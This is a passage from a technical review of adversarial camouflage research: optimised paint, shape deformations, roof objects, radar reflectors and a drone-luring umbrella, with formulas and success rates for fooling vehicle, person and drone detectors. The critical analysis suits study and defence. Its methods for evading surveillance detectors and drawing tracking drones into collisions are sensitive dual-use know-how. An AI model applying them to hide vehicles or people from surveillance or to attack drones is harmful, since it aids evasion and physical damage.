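The figures so far come from detectors trained on synthetic images. These detectors are poor at finding real cars. Their average precision on real LINZ photographs was 49 to 64 per cent, while the same three designs trained on real photographs reached 80 to 96 per cent. Anyone searching real images would use detectors trained on real photographs. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues also tested the textures on these detectors, again with cars rendered in Blender. The program had not used these detectors to compute the textures, so the test also measures a limited form of transfer, to the same designs with different training.

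| Texture (EASR in Blender) | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 99.5% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Windows clear | 94.6% | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| Windows clear, blocks, five learned colours | 78.1% | 68.2% | 76.2% |
| Most practical | 95.5% | 91.1% | 98.0% |
| Random, no limits | 65.2% | 70.5% | 74.5% |
| Random blocks in five fixed colours | 82.2% | 77.9% | 84.3% |

The detectors that were better at finding real cars were much easier to fool. The most practical texture hid more than nine in ten of the cars these detectors had found, but the random blocks hid about eight in ten, so net attack success was only 13 or 14 points. The texture with learned colours did worse than the random blocks against all three detectors.

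These detectors were trained only on ordinary vehicles, so they may have learned to recognise only a narrow range of cars. The elements of the random texture with no limits are so small that each pixel averages roughly 180 of them, which turns the random colours into an almost even grey. The camera would have recorded something close to a plain grey car with painted-over windows, yet the detectors missed about seven in ten of these cars. Missing windows cannot be the whole explanation, because optimised textures that left the windows clear also hid most cars.

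The random textures are weaker than the count of missed cars suggests. Random blocks hid 82 per cent of the cars that RetinaNet had found, but average precision fell by only 39 points, from 91 to 52 per cent. Many of the missed cars must still have scored higher than the false alarms, so an operator could have recovered some of them by lowering the confidence threshold. The most practical texture reduced average precision by 71 points, to about 20 per cent, so lowering the threshold would have helped much less.

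| Fall in average precision | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most practical texture | 71 points | 65 points | 74 points |
| Random blocks in five fixed colours | 39 points | 44 points | 47 points |
| Difference | 32 points | 21 points | 28 points |

By this measure, optimisation made a substantial difference, although unusual paint alone accounts for more than half of the fall. The comparison may understate the effect of optimisation because, unlike the practical texture, the random blocks covered the windows.

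These are the strongest results in the study, but the test was artificial because the detectors were trained on real photographs and tested on rendered cars. The detectors found the unaltered rendered cars well, with an average precision of 82 to 96 per cent, but a rendered car may still score lower than a real one, which would make it easier to hide. The team did not paint or wrap a real vehicle, so the study does not show how many real cars the textures would hide.

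### Scenes reconstructed from photographs

The drop from 95.8 per cent in PyTorch3D to 70.0 per cent in Blender shows how much a texture can depend on the renderer that produced it. Building the simulated scene from photographs of a real one can reduce this dependence. Lou and colleagues do this in R-PGA with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a large number of soft, coloured blobs instead of a mesh. Each blob has a position, a size, a direction and an opacity. The software adjusts the blobs until the rendered scene matches photographs taken from several viewpoints. Rendering is fast and differentiable, so an attacker can optimise the colours of the blobs on the vehicle.

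Ordinary Gaussian splatting lets the colour of a blob change with the viewing direction to reproduce highlights and reflections. An optimiser can therefore give the same spot on a car one colour from the left and another from the right, which ordinary paint cannot do. Lou and colleagues found this problem in their earlier version. R-PGA stores the surface colour separately from properties such as roughness, and calculates the effect of light afterwards. The car then has one fixed texture, which the program can test under different lighting. A separate image model changes the background to match the lighting.

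Expectation over Transformation lowers only the average score, so a texture can still fail badly in a few views. R-PGA therefore also searches for the combinations of angle, distance and light in which the texture does worst, and concentrates on improving it there. Lou and colleagues report that R-PGA reduced average precision further than the best competing method, by 6.56 per cent in digital tests and 6.12 per cent in physical ones.

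The attack targets the detectors of self-driving cars, so these gains are not evidence that it would fool aerial detectors. Of its two main ideas, better lighting would probably help with any outdoor image. The search for difficult angles would probably help more against a drone that circles a vehicle than against a survey aircraft that photographs it from almost directly overhead, where the view changes much less.

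## Changing a vehicle's shape and adding objects

Paint changes a car's colours but leaves its outline and shadow unchanged. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues therefore also used their program to change the car's shape, first on its own and then together with the texture. Other researchers have added a separate object to the scene instead of changing the target, though almost always for street-level cameras.

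### How a program changes the shape

The optimisation uses the same rendering cycle as a texture attack, except that the renderer calculates how each pixel would change if a vertex of the mesh moved. Moving a vertex shifts the car's outline and tilts the surrounding faces, which makes them look lighter or darker.

Yeghiazaryan and colleagues stored the changes in a displacement map, a 64 by 64 greyscale image. The UV map links each of the car's roughly 1,000 vertices to a point in this image, and the value there sets how far the vertex moves. Each vertex moves directly away from the centre of the car, so the body can bulge but not shrink. All the car models share one displacement map.

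The team imposed two rules. The map has to be symmetrical about the car's long axis, so that both sides bulge equally and the weight stays balanced. There is also a limit on how far any vertex can move, which the team set as a fraction of the car's width. If M is this fraction (the perturbation magnitude), W the width of the car and d the value for a vertex, then:

movement = M × W × σ(d), where σ(d) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

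The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so no vertex can move farther than M × W. With a magnitude of 0.4 and a car 1.8 metres wide, the limit is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72 metres. A value of 2 for d would move the vertex 0.63 metres, and a value of −2 would move it 9 centimetres. (The printed formula gives half the limit when d is zero. The team describes a map of zeros as an undeformed car, so its code presumably differs in some detail.)

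A limit of 0.72 metres allows very large changes. If both sides moved straight out by the full amount, the car would be 3.24 metres wide, whereas the legal limit for most lorries on European roads is 2.55 metres. In the LINZ photographs, its width would grow from 14 pixels to 26. This kind of change easily survives the band limit that removes fine detail from a texture.

### Choosing how far to deform the car

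A larger deformation hides the car better but is harder to build. To choose a compromise, the team defined practicality as 1 − M and combined it with the effective attack success rate (EASR) in a harmonic mean:

score = 2 × EASR × practicality ÷ (EASR + practicality)

When only the shape was changed, the best score was 0.72, at a deformation magnitude of 0.4. EASR was 89.8 per cent in PyTorch3D, the renderer used for the optimisation, and practicality was 0.6. A magnitude of 0.2 would have scored higher if its EASR had been above about 65 per cent, so smaller deformations evidently hid far fewer cars.

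The scoring rule is arbitrary, since nothing shows that moving the bodywork by another tenth of the car's width is as bad as losing ten points of practicality on this scale. It also ruled out some combinations of texture and deformation before they were tested. The unrestricted texture scores 0.98 without deformation, but would score only 0.95 with a deformation of magnitude 0.1, even if that hid every car. The team therefore kept the original shape for this texture and three others that worked well in PyTorch3D, and did not test deformed versions of them in Blender, the more realistic renderer. The unrestricted texture was less effective in Blender, so changing the car's shape might have helped there.

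### Is shape weaker than texture?

Yeghiazaryan and colleagues conclude that changing the shape alone is less effective than changing the texture, but their figures support this in only one of the two renderers. The table gives the mean for three detectors trained on synthetic images, and the largest movement allowed on a car 1.8 metres wide.

| Design | Largest movement | EASR, PyTorch3D | EASR, Blender | AP drop, PyTorch3D | AP drop, Blender |
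|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture with no limits | none | 95.8% | 70.0% | 51 points | 63 points |
| Texture with five fixed colours | none | 37.2% | 56.0% | 8 points | 48 points |
| Shape alone | 0.72 m | 89.8% | 78.9% | 53 points | 72 points |
| Fixed colours, then shape | 0.36 m | 86.8% | 70.4% | 18 points | 63 points |
| Fixed colours and shape, alternating | 0.36 m | 87.1% | 68.1% | 37 points | 63 points |
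| Fixed colours in blocks, then shape | 0.36 m | 86.8% | 75.8% | 36 points | 69 points |
| Fixed colours in blocks and shape, alternating | 0.36 m | 89.3% | 77.9% | 38 points | 71 points |

In PyTorch3D, the unrestricted texture had an EASR 6 points higher than changing the shape alone. Their drops in average precision (AP) were about equal, differing by only 2 points. That difference is too small to matter, because the team appears to have scored the unrestricted texture twice, getting a drop of 51 points the first time and 55 the second. In Blender, changing the shape alone had an EASR 9 points higher than the unrestricted texture, and it caused the largest AP drop of any design in the study.

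Shape changes may simply transfer better between renderers than textures do. When the renderer changed from PyTorch3D to Blender, EASR fell by 26 points for the unrestricted texture but by only 11 for the shape attack. A texture's effect depends on how the renderer reproduces colours under a particular light, whereas a half-metre bulge changes the vehicle's outline in any light.

The other possibility is that the detectors missed the deformed cars because the cars no longer looked much like cars. The team tested random textures but not random shapes, so the results do not show how much optimising the shape contributed. Random blocks of colour hid some cars, and adding a random bulge or enlarging the car evenly on all sides might also hide some. Without a test of such shapes, the cars they would have hidden cannot be subtracted from the 78.9 per cent success rate.

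### Combining shape and texture

The team combined texture and shape optimisation in two ways. The first finished the texture, then optimised the shape of the textured car. The second alternated between texture and shape, switching after a fixed number of steps, until neither improved. Alternating made little difference to EASR, raising or lowering it by up to about 2.5 points, and each design came from a single run.

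Changing the shape as well helped the weaker textures most. With five fixed colours, EASR in PyTorch3D rose from 37 to 87 per cent when the program could also move the bodywork by up to 0.36 metres. In Blender, it rose by 12 to 14 points. When the fixed colours also had to form blocks, EASR in Blender rose more, from 56 to 78 per cent with the alternating method. This design did almost as well as shape alone with half the permitted movement.

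EASR overstates the strength of some of these designs. When the program optimised fixed colours first and shape second, the detectors missed most of the cars in PyTorch3D, but AP fell by only 18 points, so a lower threshold would have recovered many of them. Optimising shape alone gave a similar EASR but reduced AP by 53 points.

The combined designs cover the car's windows, because these are hard to locate on a deformed mesh, so nobody could drive the car. On the team's practicality scale, the best texture scores +3, shape alone scores −3, and the combined design with coloured blocks scores −2. The team did not build any of these vehicles and considers the cost of building them uncertain. The results come from simulated cars, and it is not known whether panels of foam, metal or cloth could reproduce the shapes closely enough to work.

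### Small deformations and the view from one side

Earlier researchers tried to fool models with much smaller changes of shape. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *MeshAdv*, took models of aeroplanes, bicycles, chairs and other objects in a single plain colour, so that only their shape could identify them. They then moved the vertices slightly until an image classifier gave a particular wrong label. To keep the surface smooth, they penalised any vertex that moved differently from its neighbours:

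penalty = Σ |movement of vertex − movement of neighbour|²

The penalty is zero if two neighbouring vertices both move 1 centimetre in the same direction but positive if only one of them moves, so whole areas tend to shift together and the surface doesn't become spiky. People who saw the altered objects for two seconds still chose the right label over the false one in 99 per cent of trials.

Nearly every attack succeeded when the camera and light stayed as they were during the optimisation, but fewer succeeded from new viewpoints. Xiao and colleagues optimised some shapes for several camera directions around the object and tested them from 20 others in the same range. The success rate was 79 per cent with 15 training views spread over 15 degrees, 48 per cent with 15 views over 60 degrees, and 28 per cent with five views over 60 degrees. A drone can approach a vehicle from any side, so an attack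 on aerial detectors has to work over a much wider range of angles.

The shapes were also less effective in a more realistic renderer, even with the same camera and lighting. About 60 per cent still received a wrong label, but seldom the one the researchers had chosen.

The largest changes occurred at sharply curved areas near the camera, such as edges, where a small movement changes the surface's direction and therefore its shading. Such subtle changes would probably fade in an aerial photograph. A ridge 1 centimetre high is less than a tenth of a pixel wide in the LINZ images, so its light and dark sides would blend into one colour.

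*MeshAdv* also includes a few attacks on the detector YOLOv3. In one, the researchers placed a model rabbit on a desk in a rendered room and changed the rabbit's shape, which made the detector miss the desk. In another, they added an object to a street photograph to make the detector miss either a dog or a bicycle. The paper gives single examples of these attacks and no success rate, but they show that an altered object can hide something next to it from a detector.

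### Objects on car roofs

Researchers working on self-driving cars developed this idea into an object that hides a car when placed on its roof. Many self-driving cars carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and records the surroundings as a cloud of points. A solid object changes those points much more than paint does. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020) introduced a shape that an attacker could 3D-print and put on any car. The shape hid 32.3 per cent of cars from one lidar detector.

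In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (2021), Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues extended the attack to models that use both camera and lidar. They started with a sphere 80 centimetres across and optimised its shape and colours over thousands of street scenes. They tested it on Frustum-PointNet, which runs an image detector and then examines the lidar points inside each box, and on EPNet, which combines the camera and lidar data throughout. The control was a plain grey sphere.

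| Object on the roof | Cars hidden from Frustum-PointNet | Cars hidden from EPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey sphere | 24.4% | 5.5% |
| Optimised shape, aimed at lidar | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| Optimised colours, aimed at the camera | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| Optimised shape and colours | 55.6% | 63.2% |

The attack's success rate exceeded the sphere's by 31 points against Frustum-PointNet and 58 against EPNet. Most of the effect on EPNet came from colour. Changing the shape of a grey object hid hardly any more cars than the sphere did, but shape added 15 points when the object also had optimised colours. By contrast, shape alone hid most cars in the overhead simulations, where the program could deform the whole car.

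The researchers counted a car as found only if the predicted box overlapped the true one by more than 0.7, so some cars classed as hidden still had a predicted box. Frustum-PointNet is built on the assumption that every region it examines contains a car, and it still found many of these cars when the researchers accepted less overlap.

*Towards Universal Physical Attacks on Cascaded Camera-LiDAR 3D Object Detection Models* (2021), an earlier paper from the same group, reports that an adversarial roof object cut the AP of Frustum-PointNet from 84 to 23 per cent in scenes of moderate difficulty. The paper has no plain object for comparison. In the later tests, the grey sphere alone reduced AP from 85 to 51 per cent, so more than half of the original fall could have come from putting any object on the roof.

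*SABER* (2025) optimises the shape and appearance of an object placed beside a vehicle to make detectors miss the vehicle and report false objects elsewhere. The detectors it attacks produce a "bird's-eye view", but they build this map of the road from cameras mounted on a car, not from aerial photographs.

### Added objects seen from above

Nobody appears to have published a test of a separate, optimised 3D object against a detector for ordinary overhead photographs. Even flat patches have had few outdoor trials, and in June 2026 Woo and Lee still described physical attacks on aerial imagery as relatively underexplored. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), which uses the LINZ photographs, edits flat images and leaves 3D geometry to future work. Crews in the war in Ukraine have laid tyres on parked aircraft, but nobody is known to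 have used a detector to optimise their arrangement.

Geometry suggests that a raised object would help mainly in slanted views. From directly overhead, a roof object 80 centimetres wide covers 0.64 square metres, less than the poster-sized roof patch in earlier trials, and spans only six pixels in the LINZ photographs. At a nadir angle of 60 degrees, an 80-centimetre flat panel appears 40 centimetres long, while a cube of the same width appears 109 centimetres long because its side is also visible. An object could therefore keep its pattern visible to a low drone when a flat patch would barely be visible. The object would also cast a shadow that moves during the day, and nobody has tested whether the shadow would help or harm the attack.

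The closest overhead study, *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), uses synthetic aperture radar, in which an aircraft or satellite sends out microwave pulses as it flies and combines the echoes into an image. *SAIPAS* simulated small metal corner reflectors on and around military vehicles. A corner reflector sends a pulse back towards its source, so it appears as a bright spot. A program searched for reflector positions and orientations that would make a recognition model mislabel the vehicle from any direction.

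With four reflectors, the model mislabelled 69.1 per cent of the images it had previously labelled correctly. When the team placed the reflectors at random but still covered every direction, the rate was only 7.4 per cent, so the arrangement mattered far more than the bright spots. The rate rose to 82.2 per cent with eight reflectors and fell to 40.7 per cent with three.

These results provide little evidence about attacks on camera images. A reflector 30 centimetres wide is only about one pixel across in the simulated radar image, yet it can be half as bright as the brightest parts of a vehicle. An ordinary object of that size would not stand out this way in a photograph. The model also only classified vehicles by type, so a wrong label counted as success even though the vehicle remained visible. Lemeire and colleagues left out radar shadows and echoes between the vehicle and the reflectors,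 and they report that nobody has yet validated such an attack in flight.

### An umbrella that misleads a tracking drone

Researchers have tested one added object, a patterned umbrella, against drones in flight, but it is meant to fool a tracker rather than a detector. Many consumer drones can follow a person the user selects on a screen. The tracker stores a picture of that person and puts a box around the best match in each new frame. The drone steers to keep the box centered and at its original size.

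Xie, Fakih and colleagues, in *FlyTrap*, a paper presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, exploited this use of box size to judge distance. The person opens the umbrella towards the drone, and its pattern makes the tracker draw too small a box. The drone responds as if the person had moved away and flies closer. In simplified form:

new distance = old distance × (width of false box ÷ width of true box)

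A drone following from 15 metres will approach to 9 metres if the false box is 60 per cent as wide as the true one. The umbrella is three-dimensional, but the team optimised only its printed pattern.

The team first tested trackers whose design it knew. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone forward by hand, instead of flying it, until the tracker's box regained its original size. The strongest patterns brought the drone close to the person in every trial. The team then flew three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, ten times each, without knowing how their trackers worked. One umbrella fooled all three models, though not on every flight, and the other patterns failed. The DJI Mini 4 Pro came closer but did not crash, while the two lighter drones sometimes hit the umbrella. UC Irvine (2026), the team's university, says that the researchers reported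 the weakness to both manufacturers, and that criminals could use the method against police drones and people could use it against drones stalking them.

These flights are good evidence that a printed pattern can affect a commercial drone outdoors, but the conditions favoured the attack. Consumer drones usually follow a person from within about 20 metres, and the person can point the umbrella at the camera. A vehicle is much farther from an aerial survey camera, and its driver may not know the camera is there.

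A pattern that hides a car lowers the detector's score, but Xie and colleagues' umbrella had to keep the tracker's confidence high because a drone ignores boxes that the tracker scores as unreliable. If the tracker lost the person, the drone would not fly closer and its operator could select the target again. A successful umbrella therefore leaves the person inside or near a box of the wrong size that the tracker scores highly. An operator watching the screen could still see that the box was wrong.

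## Patterns designed to match their surroundings

When a program can use any colour to fool a detector, the resulting texture tends to be garish, like the pure reds and greens in Yeghiazaryan and colleagues' unrestricted textures. This is probably because many colour changes keep lowering the detector's score until the colour reaches the end of its range, and the loss has no term to limit them. People notice such patterns easily, and software can search for them too.

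### Searching for the patches

Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, measured how easily a second detector could find adversarial patches. He started with ten published patches, some from Simen Thys's team and some from Adhikari and colleagues, and pasted them onto 1,667 satellite image tiles. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, a shorter account of this test, he explains that he varied their size and position at random. He trained a detector on these tiles and tested it on 1,029 others, using the F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms at one detection threshold:

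F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The patch detector scored 0.999 out of 1, so it found almost every patch with almost no false alarms. Anyone searching aerial images could run a patch detector like this alongside the vehicle detector, and the patch would reveal the vehicle it was meant to hide.

Van Etten next tried to make patches that were harder to find. He trained a detector on VisDrone drone photographs to recognise buses, cars, trucks and vans, and optimised 24 patches of varying size, colour and transparency against it. He then trained a new patch finder on ten of the patches and tested it on all 24.

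| Patch | F1 for vehicles | F1 for the patch itself |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.55 | – |
| Average of all 24 patches | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Large, half-transparent colour patch | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Opaque black-and-white patch | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Partly transparent black-and-white patch | 0.38 | 0.12 |

The patches were on average 24 per cent easier to find than uncovered vehicles (0.68 against 0.55), and 19 of the 24 patches were easier to find. Larger and more opaque patches generally hid vehicles better, but the patch finder also detected them more easily. It detected most of the patches it had not seen in training almost as well as the ten it had.

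The finder missed only the two black-and-white patches in the table, one of which was the strongest patch in the study. Van Etten suggests that it missed them because its training patches were mostly in colour. But two of those training patches were labelled grey, and the finder scored between 0.61 and 0.89 on four other grey patches outside its training set. Lack of colour alone is therefore not enough to avoid detection. Adding the two black-and-white patches to the training set might have been enough for the finder to detect them, but he did not test this.

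The study gives stronger evidence that patches can be detected than that they hide vehicles. Van Etten did not test random or plain patches, so part of the fall from 0.55 to 0.38 may come from covering the vehicles. Vehicles that the detector found but mislabeled also counted as errors. Twenty-two of the 24 patches were partly transparent, so each vehicle's own paint showed through. Software can blend a pattern with any car like this, but an ordinary opaque print cannot. Later patch detectors, such as *NAPGuard* (2024), also target less conspicuous, natural-looking patches.

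### Adding a colour penalty to the loss

The most direct way to mute a pattern is to add a penalty to the loss for colours that differ from the surroundings:

total loss = detection loss + λ × colour penalty

The weight λ sets how much the match matters. The two terms compete whenever the colours that best fool the detector differ from those of the ground. Suppose the ground has a value of 0.4 in one colour channel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A car with a pattern of that value scores 0.9, and its score falls by 0.05 for every 0.1 added to the pattern's value, c. With a squared penalty, the loss is:

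loss = 0.9 − 0.5 × (c − 0.4) + λ × (c − 0.4)²

With no penalty, the program raises c to its maximum of 1, and the car's score falls to 0.60. With λ at 1, the best value of c is 0.65 and the score is 0.78. With λ at 5, c is 0.45, close to the ground colour, but the score is 0.88, so the attack has almost no effect.

A real pattern has many colour values, so small departures from the ground colour can together lower the detector's score by a large amount. A muted pattern can therefore still work, provided the camera is close enough to record those small differences.

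In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this kind of loss to design clothing that hides people from drones. Their colour penalty compares the pattern with a set of typical military colours, such as jungle green, desert yellow and urban grey, and gives more weight to those that suit the location. In simplified form, the penalty sums the squared distance between each part of the pattern and the nearest military colour. If the nearest colour is a green of (0.2, 0.4, 0.2), a similar green of (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) adds 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, while a vivid green of (0, 1, 0) adds 0.44.

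Colour alone would allow a plain green suit, so a further term controls how much the pattern varies within small areas:

pattern penalty = (local variance − target variance)²

This term penalises both flat colour and very busy designs. The detection term is the largest overlap between the real person and any box labelled "person" that scores above the confidence threshold. The attack can therefore succeed by lowering the box's score, changing its label or moving it away from the person.

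Yan and colleagues generated the pattern with an image model guided by a word such as "trunk", and rendered it on moving human figures. They estimated the lighting in each background photograph and lit the figure to match. The camera circled the figure but stayed between 2 and 18 degrees above the horizontal (nadir angles of 72 to 88 degrees). These angles match the view from a low drone looking across a field, not from one looking down on a person.

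In digital tests, clothing optimised against Faster R-CNN hid the person from it in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for the best earlier method. Against YOLOv8, the rates were 67 and 58 per cent. These figures include any people the detector would have missed in ordinary clothes. When the person's size was not varied during optimisation, the rate against Faster R-CNN was only 59 per cent.

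Including the colour and pattern penalties raised the colour similarity between the clothing and the background from 64 to 75 per cent. But the paper gives no attack success rate for clothing made without the penalties, so it does not show how much the better match weakened the attack. The team also printed the pattern on a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers and used a drone to film a person wearing them. They report that the clothing still worked as the person's posture, distance and angle changed, but they do not compare it with plain or ordinary camouflage clothing.

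### Patches that look like rust, sand or grass

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rust-Style Patch*, make an adversarial patch look like rust, which people expect to see on metal. They use style transfer, which applies the texture of one picture to the contents of another. To keep the patch small, they add rust only to the areas of the object that most influence the detector, up to a set size limit.

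Their digital tests show how area affects attack success and visibility. They measured visibility with structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 if the images are identical.

| Patch size ratio | Attack success rate | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0% | 7.7% | 0.985 |
| 10.2% | 61.5% | 0.917 |
| 13.5% | 95.7% | 0.913 |
| 20.4% | 96.2% | 0.897 |
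| 40.0% | 97.1% | 0.812 |

The smallest patch was the least visible but hid almost nothing. Success rose steeply as the ratio increased to 13.5 per cent, but tripling the ratio from there added less than 2 points.

The figures in the table come from everyday photographs. On NWPU VHR-10, a collection of overhead images, the success rate was 78.2 per cent. In the physical tests that accompanied the work on everyday photographs, the patches succeeded in 71 per cent of cases indoors and 65 per cent outdoors. The indoor rate was only 22 per cent when the optimisation did not adjust for physical conditions. Deng and colleagues compared their patches with clean objects and two earlier attacks, but not with ordinary rust, so some of the effect could come from making the object look damaged.

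Kong, Liang and Ren (2024), in *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, made car-roof patches in the colours of sand and grass. They used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions by removing noise step by step. Their program starts with a patch in the colours of the ground and adds an adjustable pattern, which is zero at first. Stable Diffusion then redraws the patch to match a short description, such as one of desert sand. The description keeps the colours close to sand's but lets the texture vary, so adjusting the pattern mainly changes the texture. The program improves the pattern with the usual optimisation loop for patches.

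The team optimised the patches on photographs of car parks taken from about 40 metres and tested them digitally on a different set of drone photographs. The patches covered 30 per cent of each vehicle. For comparison, the team also tested two older designs, one made with Thys's method and one with that of Samridha Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas. Both were tested in their original colours and with a tint towards the colour of the ground.

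The table gives their results against four versions of YOLOv5, two trained on everyday photographs and two on drone photographs. The mAP scores are scaled so that the score without a patch is 100. The colour difference is on a scale designed to match human vision, where 0 means identical and about 1 is the smallest difference people can usually see.

| Patch | Colour difference from ground | Everyday, model 1 | Everyday, model 2 | Drone, model 1 | Drone, model 2 |
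|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys's method, original | 56 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 20.2 |
| Thys's method, tinted | 7 | 9.9 | 7.6 | 16.4 | 24.2 |
| New method, sand | 7 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 15.5 | 21.4 |
| Shrestha's method, original | 58 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 12.1 |
| Shrestha's method, tinted | 15 | 11.0 | 5.8 | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| New method, grass | 13 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 12.0 |
| Random patch | – | 11.4 | 11.6 | 19.0 | 26.3 |

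Tinting an old patch weakened it against every detector, but including the colour limit in the optimisation preserved most of the attack's effect. The sand and grass patches came within 2 points of the original designs.

However, the random patch alone reduced mAP from 100 to between 11 and 26. The sand and grass patches lowered it by only about 4 to 14 points more, so most of the drop came from covering the car. Kong and colleagues did not test a plain sand or green patch. That control is especially important because their method relies mainly on texture, and at high altitude the band limit would leave little more than a plain sand-coloured square.

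A small physical test gave a similar result. The team put a patch 2 centimetres wide on the roof of a model car and photographed it on grass and sand from distances that imitated a drone at 30 to 60 metres. On grass, mAP was 27.4 per cent with their patch and 30.8 per cent with an older one, a difference too small to show that the colour match helped.

### Repainting the whole vehicle in a photograph

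*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, posted in March 2026, includes the most useful control among the overhead studies. The researchers trained an image generator to repaint vehicles in real photographs, including aerial ones from LINZ. One kind of camouflage copies the area immediately around the vehicle, while the other copies something common in that type of scene, such as a house in a residential area, a field in farmland or a tree in a car park. A car with the second kind would not need repainting every time it moved.

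The training has two stages, and only the second uses the detector. In the first, the generator learns to give the vehicle the style of the reference area. The program measures how well the styles match by comparing average features from a neural network. A separate penalty keeps the vehicle's light and dark areas close to the original, so that its shape remains recognisable. In the second stage, the program adds a detection loss that is lower when the detector classifies the vehicle as background. It also penalises changes from the first-stage colours, because the detection loss otherwise causes the generator to shift them.

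Stopping after the first stage produces camouflage that has not been optimised against a detector. The table compares this camouflage with the finished attack, giving average precision (%) on 728 LINZ test images. ViTDet is a transformer-based detector.

| Appearance of the car | Faster R-CNN | ViTDet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Matched to surroundings, first stage only | 92.4 | 85.2 |
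| Matched to surroundings, with attack | 18.3 | 13.7 |
| Matched to scene object, first stage only | 77.2 | 52.9 |
| Matched to scene object, with attack | 27.5 | 11.1 |

Matching the car to its surroundings barely reduced Faster R-CNN's average precision, while adding the attack reduced it by a further 74 points. Faults in the generated images are unlikely to explain this difference, since the same generator produced the cars with and without the attack. Camouflage that made the car look like an object in the scene, such as a roof or a tree, had a larger effect without any attack, possibly because such a car differs more from the cars in the detector's training data. With ViTDet, this camouflage alone accounted for about half of the total fall in average precision.

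This control probably understates how effective ordinary camouflage can be. The first stage preserves the car's light and dark areas, which help a detector recognise it, whereas military camouflage is often designed to break up an object's outline and shading.

The attack also had much more freedom than a real paint scheme, because the generator makes a separate design for each photograph, from a single viewpoint, and can recolour the windows. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues' textures had to work on many cars seen from different directions. The image-editing team did test scene-object designs in other settings by pasting ten repainted vehicles into new backgrounds. Average precision was 99.5 per cent for the original vehicles and 38.2 per cent for the repainted ones, but these were street-level photographs.

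For a physical test, the team attached an 18-centimetre 3D-printed car to a whiteboard and projected LINZ photographs onto the board. They then projected the camouflage onto the car and photographed it with a phone. In all nine trials the detector's score fell below 0.55, which counted as a success because the threshold was 0.948. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector might still have found the car in some trials. The room was nearly dark, so the projector supplied almost all the light. Paint in sunlight would have to produce the same colours by reflection.

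### Optimised and ordinary camouflage in the same colours

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a study of camouflage for people, separates the effects of colour and arrangement more cleanly. Its patterns are made from 256 points, each with a fixed colour from a camouflage palette and a position that the program can change. Every pixel takes the colour of its nearest point, which produces angular patches like those of some military uniforms.

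The control had the same palette and number of points, but the points were placed at random. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) reports tests of both versions on the clothes of computer-generated people, using the detector YOLOv10. Optimising the arrangement reduced average precision from 59–70 per cent to 26–29 per cent, depending on the palette. Changing the palette of a finished pattern removed most of this effect, so a pattern designed for woodland could not simply be reprinted in desert colours.

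The people in these images were not seen from the air, and the patterns covered their clothes. When the researchers instead pasted the patterns as rectangles onto people in ordinary photographs, optimisation lowered average precision by only 2 to 6 points. The closest equivalent in overhead work is Yeghiazaryan and colleagues' test of optimised and random textures in the same ground colours. Both kinds of texture hid most of the cars from detectors trained on real photographs.

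### How researchers measure what people notice

Most of these studies measure noticeability with a formula instead of asking people. SSIM measures how much an image has changed, not how well an object blends in. Painting a white car to match the grass lowers SSIM, even if the car becomes harder to see. A small patch also scores well because most of the image is unchanged. If Deng and colleagues averaged SSIM over the same area they used for the patch ratio, a patch covering 13.5 per cent of it could have an SSIM of 0.36 and still produce their overall figure of 0.913.

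Colour difference is closer to what camouflage is meant to achieve, but the result depends on what the researchers compare. Kong and colleagues compared their patch with the ground, but the patch lies on a car roof, and a sand-coloured square on a white roof is conspicuous even if it matches the desert. They also estimated human attention without human participants, using a heat map of the image areas that most affect a classifier's answer.

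Using a detector in place of human observers is especially risky for adversarial patterns. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* cites Van der Burg and colleagues' finding that a detector such as YOLO can predict how well people spot camouflaged targets, although less reliably at close range. An adversarial pattern is designed to make the detector fail, so a low detector score does not suggest that a person would also miss the target.

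Researchers showed participants vehicles edited by the new image-editing method and two others, and asked which best matched the reference area. When the reference was the vehicle's surroundings, participants chose the new method 53 per cent of the time and its closest rival 37 per cent. When it was a scene object, they chose the new method 85 per cent of the time. On LINZ photographs matched to the surroundings, however, the new method and its closest rival did about equally well. In a separate test, participants compared the full method with versions that had different parts removed, and chose the full method's vehicle as the most natural-looking in 71 per cent of LINZ trials.

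These answers show which design people thought matched best, but not whether they would overlook the vehicle. A car painted like a tree may match its reference well and still be obvious on grey tarmac. The questionnaire also marked the vehicle with a box, so participants knew where it was. A more direct test would ask people to search unmarked aerial photographs for vehicles painted with the adversarial pattern, ordinary camouflage or normal paint, and compare how many of each they found.

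## Printed patterns tested from the air

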